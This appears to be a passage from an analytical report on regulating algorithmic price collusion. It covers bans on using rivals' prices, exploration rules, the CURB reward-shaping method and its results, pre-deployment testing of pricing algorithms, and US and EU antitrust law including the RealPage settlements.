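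For a market with only two prices, Harrington says the right rule is to ban any algorithm that bases its price on a rival's past prices. This would outlaw both the grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Fixed policies that ignore the rival's prices can form an equilibrium only at one-shot Nash prices, so the case for the ban is strong if firms always reach equilibrium. Harrington does not recommend the rule for real markets, where firms also use rivals' prices for legitimate purposes such as estimating demand.

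### What a ban on rivals' prices would leave open

| Route to high prices | Would the ban close it? |
|---|---|
| Retaliation against price cuts the algorithm observes | Yes |
| Price wars that start when the market price or the firm's own sales fall | No |
| Self-punishment by learners that see only their own last price | No |
| Stateless learners whose estimates rise and fall together | No |
| Demand estimates that leave out the rival | No, and it could make them more common |

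A firm can often infer its rival's price from its own sales. In the earlier demand example, each firm sells 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's. If both charge 2.08, each sells about 1.25. If one firm's sales drop to 1.09 at the same price, its rival must have cut its price to about 1.67. A program that stored last period's sales could punish that cut without seeing the rival's price. Random demand makes the inference less certain, but Q-learners that saw only a noisy market price still kept most of the collusive profit.

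Courthoud uses the self-punishing learners to argue that regulators cannot identify collusive algorithms from their inputs. Banning the use of rivals' prices could even raise prices, because sellers that ignore the rival when estimating demand can settle above the Nash price. Harrington does not count this as collusion, because neither seller rewards or punishes the other.

### Rules for how algorithms learn

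Requiring more exploration addresses high prices that persist because firms never test the alternatives. It works for sellers that fit a demand line, provided the exploration never fades. It can backfire for Q-learners that see each other's prices. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, collusive equilibria were more common when exploration faded more slowly. For stateless learners, Xu and Zhao's simulations suggest directing exploration towards price cuts that might be profitable, because testing poor prices delays the competitive outcome.

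Counterfactual updating keeps the estimates for unused prices from going out of date, but it depends on information about the rival's price. A regulator could therefore hardly both require this method and ban rivals' prices as an input. Algorithms such as Exp3 avoid this conflict, but they have to keep exploring.

In simulations, random timing of price changes prevents two stateless learners from returning to a high price together. The rule would probably be less effective against collusion that relies on retaliation. Klein's sellers never changed prices at the same time, yet many learned collusive equilibria.

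Switching rivals disrupts policies that have adapted to one particular rival. A regulator cannot reassign rivals in a real market, but it could require vendors to train each algorithm against many others. This might fail because learners that see only their own last price keep similar profits against new rivals, or because training against many rivals might select for collusive rules that work with all of them. None of the studies discussed here tested such training as a remedy.

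### Penalising retaliation

A method from September 2026 changes the learner's reward instead. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, call it CURB, for "Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection". It has two parts:

1. **A penalty for retaliation.** Over the last 500 periods, the learner compares the prices it charged after its rival priced below the recent median with those it charged after higher prices. The difference between the two distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the total variation distance. If the learner prices low 90 percent of the time after a rival's cut and 20 percent otherwise, the distance is 0.7. The method multiplies this by a penalty strength λ and subtracts the result from the learner's profit.
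2. **Invented experiences.** Every 100 periods, the learner updates its estimates with five made-up cases in which it undercuts and its rival does not retaliate.

The second part is necessary because two learners could stop retaliating and still both charge the monopoly price.

Sivachandran and Paleja tested CURB in the standard market, with 20 runs of three million periods for each setting. They also tried two rules for online marketplaces. One, price-directed prominence, decides which seller to show buyers from current prices, and the other also considers past prices. They trained algorithms under each marketplace rule and then tested them without it:

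| Training | Average prices of the two firms | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Prominence based on current prices | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Prominence based on current and past prices | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.473 and 1.475 | 0.003 |

In the second row, the market looks almost competitive by the profit index, but one firm charges far more than the Nash price, and the price index is about 0.24.

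On its own, CURB's penalty reduced profits only partly, and the invented experiences had little effect without it. When Sivachandran and Paleja trained learners with only the penalty and then forced one to cut its price, its rival no longer responded. With λ at 0.5, the full method also brought profits close to the Nash level with three firms and in a market where firms choose outputs. It substantially reduced collusion between deep Q-networks.

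The theory behind CURB is weaker than these results. Sivachandran and Paleja claim that, with two players and a large enough penalty, Q-learning cannot come to rest at an equilibrium that relies on punishment. But once both policies have settled, the penalty is the same in every period, whatever price the firm charges next. It therefore lowers all Q-values equally and does not change which price has the highest one.

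The grim trigger in the two-price game shows the problem. With a discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 5 per period subtracts 5/0.05 = 100 from every Q-value:

| Situation and price | Q-value without penalty | Q-value with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both priced high last period: high | 200 | 100 |
| Both priced high last period: low | 90 | −10 |
| Any other state: high | 76 | −24 |
| Any other state: low | 80 | −20 |

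The firm still prices high in the first situation and low in the second. The proof assumes the firm would switch to a different policy with no penalty, but Q-learning compares prices one at a time, not whole policies.

The simulations are therefore the main evidence for CURB. It may work because, during learning, the penalty lowers only the estimates for prices the firm charges. Other prices then look better by comparison, so the firm tries them.

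CURB also needs a lot of information. The penalty requires rivals' past prices, and the invented experiences used profits calculated from the true demand formula, which a real firm would have to estimate.

### Would a firm adopt these rules?

In the standard market, moving from a profit index of 0.88 to zero would cut each firm's profit by almost a third. If only one firm stopped retaliating, it might do even worse, because its rival could undercut it without consequences. In Conjeaud's model, a firm whose rival never explores does best by not exploring either, so firms have a similar reason not to volunteer to explore more.

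Someone else, such as a regulator or an online marketplace, would therefore have to impose most of these rules and specify their settings. Otherwise, a firm could claim to use CURB but set λ to 0.05, which had almost no effect in the simulations.

Firms have a reason to look for profitable deviations against a rival's current policy, and the 2026 audit found that these usually exist. A firm that used one would earn more and make the high price harder to sustain, at least until its rival adapted.

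### Testing algorithms before deployment

Developers or regulators could freeze an algorithm and test it in a simulated market, where they know demand and costs. Several tests from earlier sections would be useful together:

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pair the policy with new partners | Whether high prices depend on the training partner | Collusion that returns when learning resumes |
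| Force one firm to cut its price | Whether the rival responds and whether this cut pays | Longer deviations, or cuts by the other firm |
| Force one firm to raise its price | Whether the rival also cuts its price after a rise | Whether the response is deliberate punishment, since a grim trigger reacts to rises too |
| Compute the best response to each policy | Whether either firm could gain by changing its whole policy | Whether the price is competitive |

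Computing each firm's best response is the strongest test of whether play is an equilibrium, but a regulator must not treat a pass as a sign of competition. Two firms playing grim-trigger strategies pass and two firms that always price high fail, although customers pay the same price in both cases. To distinguish either case from competition, the regulator must also compare prices with the one-shot Nash level.

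Courthoud proposes retraining one algorithm against its frozen rival and treating any gain as evidence of collusion. To avoid experimenting on customers, he also tried a version that uses only one firm's past data. It takes the latest observed profit and next state for each combination of state and price, computes the best policy from them, and checks whether it differs from the current one. The new policy led to more competitive prices when the learners had been pricing high, but not when the rival always charged the Nash price. For learners that saw both prices, it did not earn significantly more, probably because it relied on too few observations. Both versions would miss a pair of algorithms that had reached a true collusive equilibrium, because retraining cannot improve on a best response.

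Harrington identifies practical obstacles to testing. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about how it sets prices, and testers can try only a small share of all possible market conditions. An algorithm that keeps learning may have changed since it set the prices under investigation, so investigators would need saved copies of earlier versions. Before deployment, a firm usually has no access to its rivals' algorithms, so it must test against substitutes.

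### What the law prohibits

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements that restrain trade. Courts have held that firms may watch each other and raise prices in parallel if they have not agreed to do so. Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* describes how the Ninth Circuit applied this principle to hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn* in August 2025. The court ruled that competitors do not form an unlawful agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

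Sethi argues that courts could still treat collusion between separately trained algorithms as a "tacit agreement". On this view, the law permits ordinary tacit collusion only because courts cannot reliably identify it or order firms to stop it without harming competition. Algorithms weaken both reasons, since courts can test a program in a simulated market and order a firm to remove a collusive feature. Sethi is proposing how courts should read the law, and most scholars Sethi surveys think the Sherman Act does not cover such cases.

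Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement. Harrington sees it as the most promising basis for his proposal. In 2024, a court allowed the commission to proceed with a claim under the act over Amazon's Project Nessie pricing algorithm. But according to Sethi, the court tied liability for such unilateral conduct to anticompetitive intent, which would be hard to prove if a learner found high prices by itself.

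European Union law leaves a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which include looser forms of coordination. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what competitors do or are likely to do, but may not use direct or indirect contact to influence each other's conduct. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm remains responsible for prices set by its algorithm. It therefore cannot blame its software for an unlawful agreement, but a violation still requires coordination.

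### The RealPage settlements and new state laws

The best-known American case concerned shared data. In August 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Fortune (2025) reported that the company agreed to settle without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

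The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) set out the terms:

- When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use other owners' nonpublic data.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- If the software limits how far a recommended rent can move in a day, the limits on increases and decreases must be the same size.
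- A court-appointed monitor checks compliance.

The restrictions on nonpublic data do not cover advertised rents, discounts or vacancies, so two landlords' algorithms could still track each other's public prices and respond to them.

North Carolina's own case over the software was still active when the judge approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a Tennessee court filing recorded approval of renters' class settlements worth nearly $360 million. These settlements set no precedent on whether the pricing was unlawful.

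The Justice Department has since applied the same distinction between public and nonpublic data to landlords. Its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) with Willow Bridge, a property company, would also bar the company from agreeing with other owners or managers, even tacitly, to use a particular pricing product. If Willow Bridge bought pricing software from a vendor other than RealPage or its resellers, the vendor would have to certify that it complied.

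Two states passed broader laws in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers "common pricing algorithms", defined as those that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such an algorithm in a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes cases easier to bring, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's Senate Bill 7882 applies only to housing. As enacted, it prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that collects and analyses several owners' data and recommends prices.

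These rules fit independent learners badly. Suppose two firms each develop a Q-learner that conditions only on that firm's own profits, and the firms exchange no data. They could charge high prices for years without an agreement, nonpublic competitor data or a common algorithm. Even if both bought the same program, California's definition would not cover it, because the program uses no competitor data.

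### Should the law target prices or conduct?

The main argument for regulating outcomes is that high prices harm customers whether or not a threat of punishment sustains them. A rule against retaliation would not address high prices that have other causes.

The difficulty is that a regulator must estimate the competitive price, which depends on firms' costs. In the standard market, the Nash price is 1.473 if production costs 1 per unit, but about 1.65 if it costs 1.2. If the cost were 1.2 but the regulator believed it was 1, it would calculate a price index of 0.39 for two firms that were competing normally. Fining them could discourage competitive pricing or force prices below a sustainable level.

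A conduct rule avoids this calculation and tells firms what they must change. Harrington cites Judge Stephen Breyer's argument that courts cannot sensibly order people to set prices without considering how competitors will react. Programmers can, however, give an algorithm that instruction, and investigators can check it. But the instruction helps only if it removes the cause of the high prices, and banning retaliation alone did not do so in the CURB experiments.

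Jason Hartline and colleagues have proposed an audit that falls between the two approaches. In simplified form, it tests whether a firm could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals actually charged. In the two-price game, a firm fails if it and its rival both keep their prices high, because a low price would have earned it 14 instead of 10. It fails whether it was following a grim trigger or had never learned that undercutting pays. The auditor needs evidence of what the unused prices would have earned, but does not need to know the competitive price.

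Sivachandran and Paleja object that such audits detect collusion without preventing it. Penalties for failing them could still give firms a reason to choose algorithms that keep testing lower prices. This kind of audit suits learners that see only their own profit better than a rule against retaliation does, because it does not require showing that one firm responded to another.
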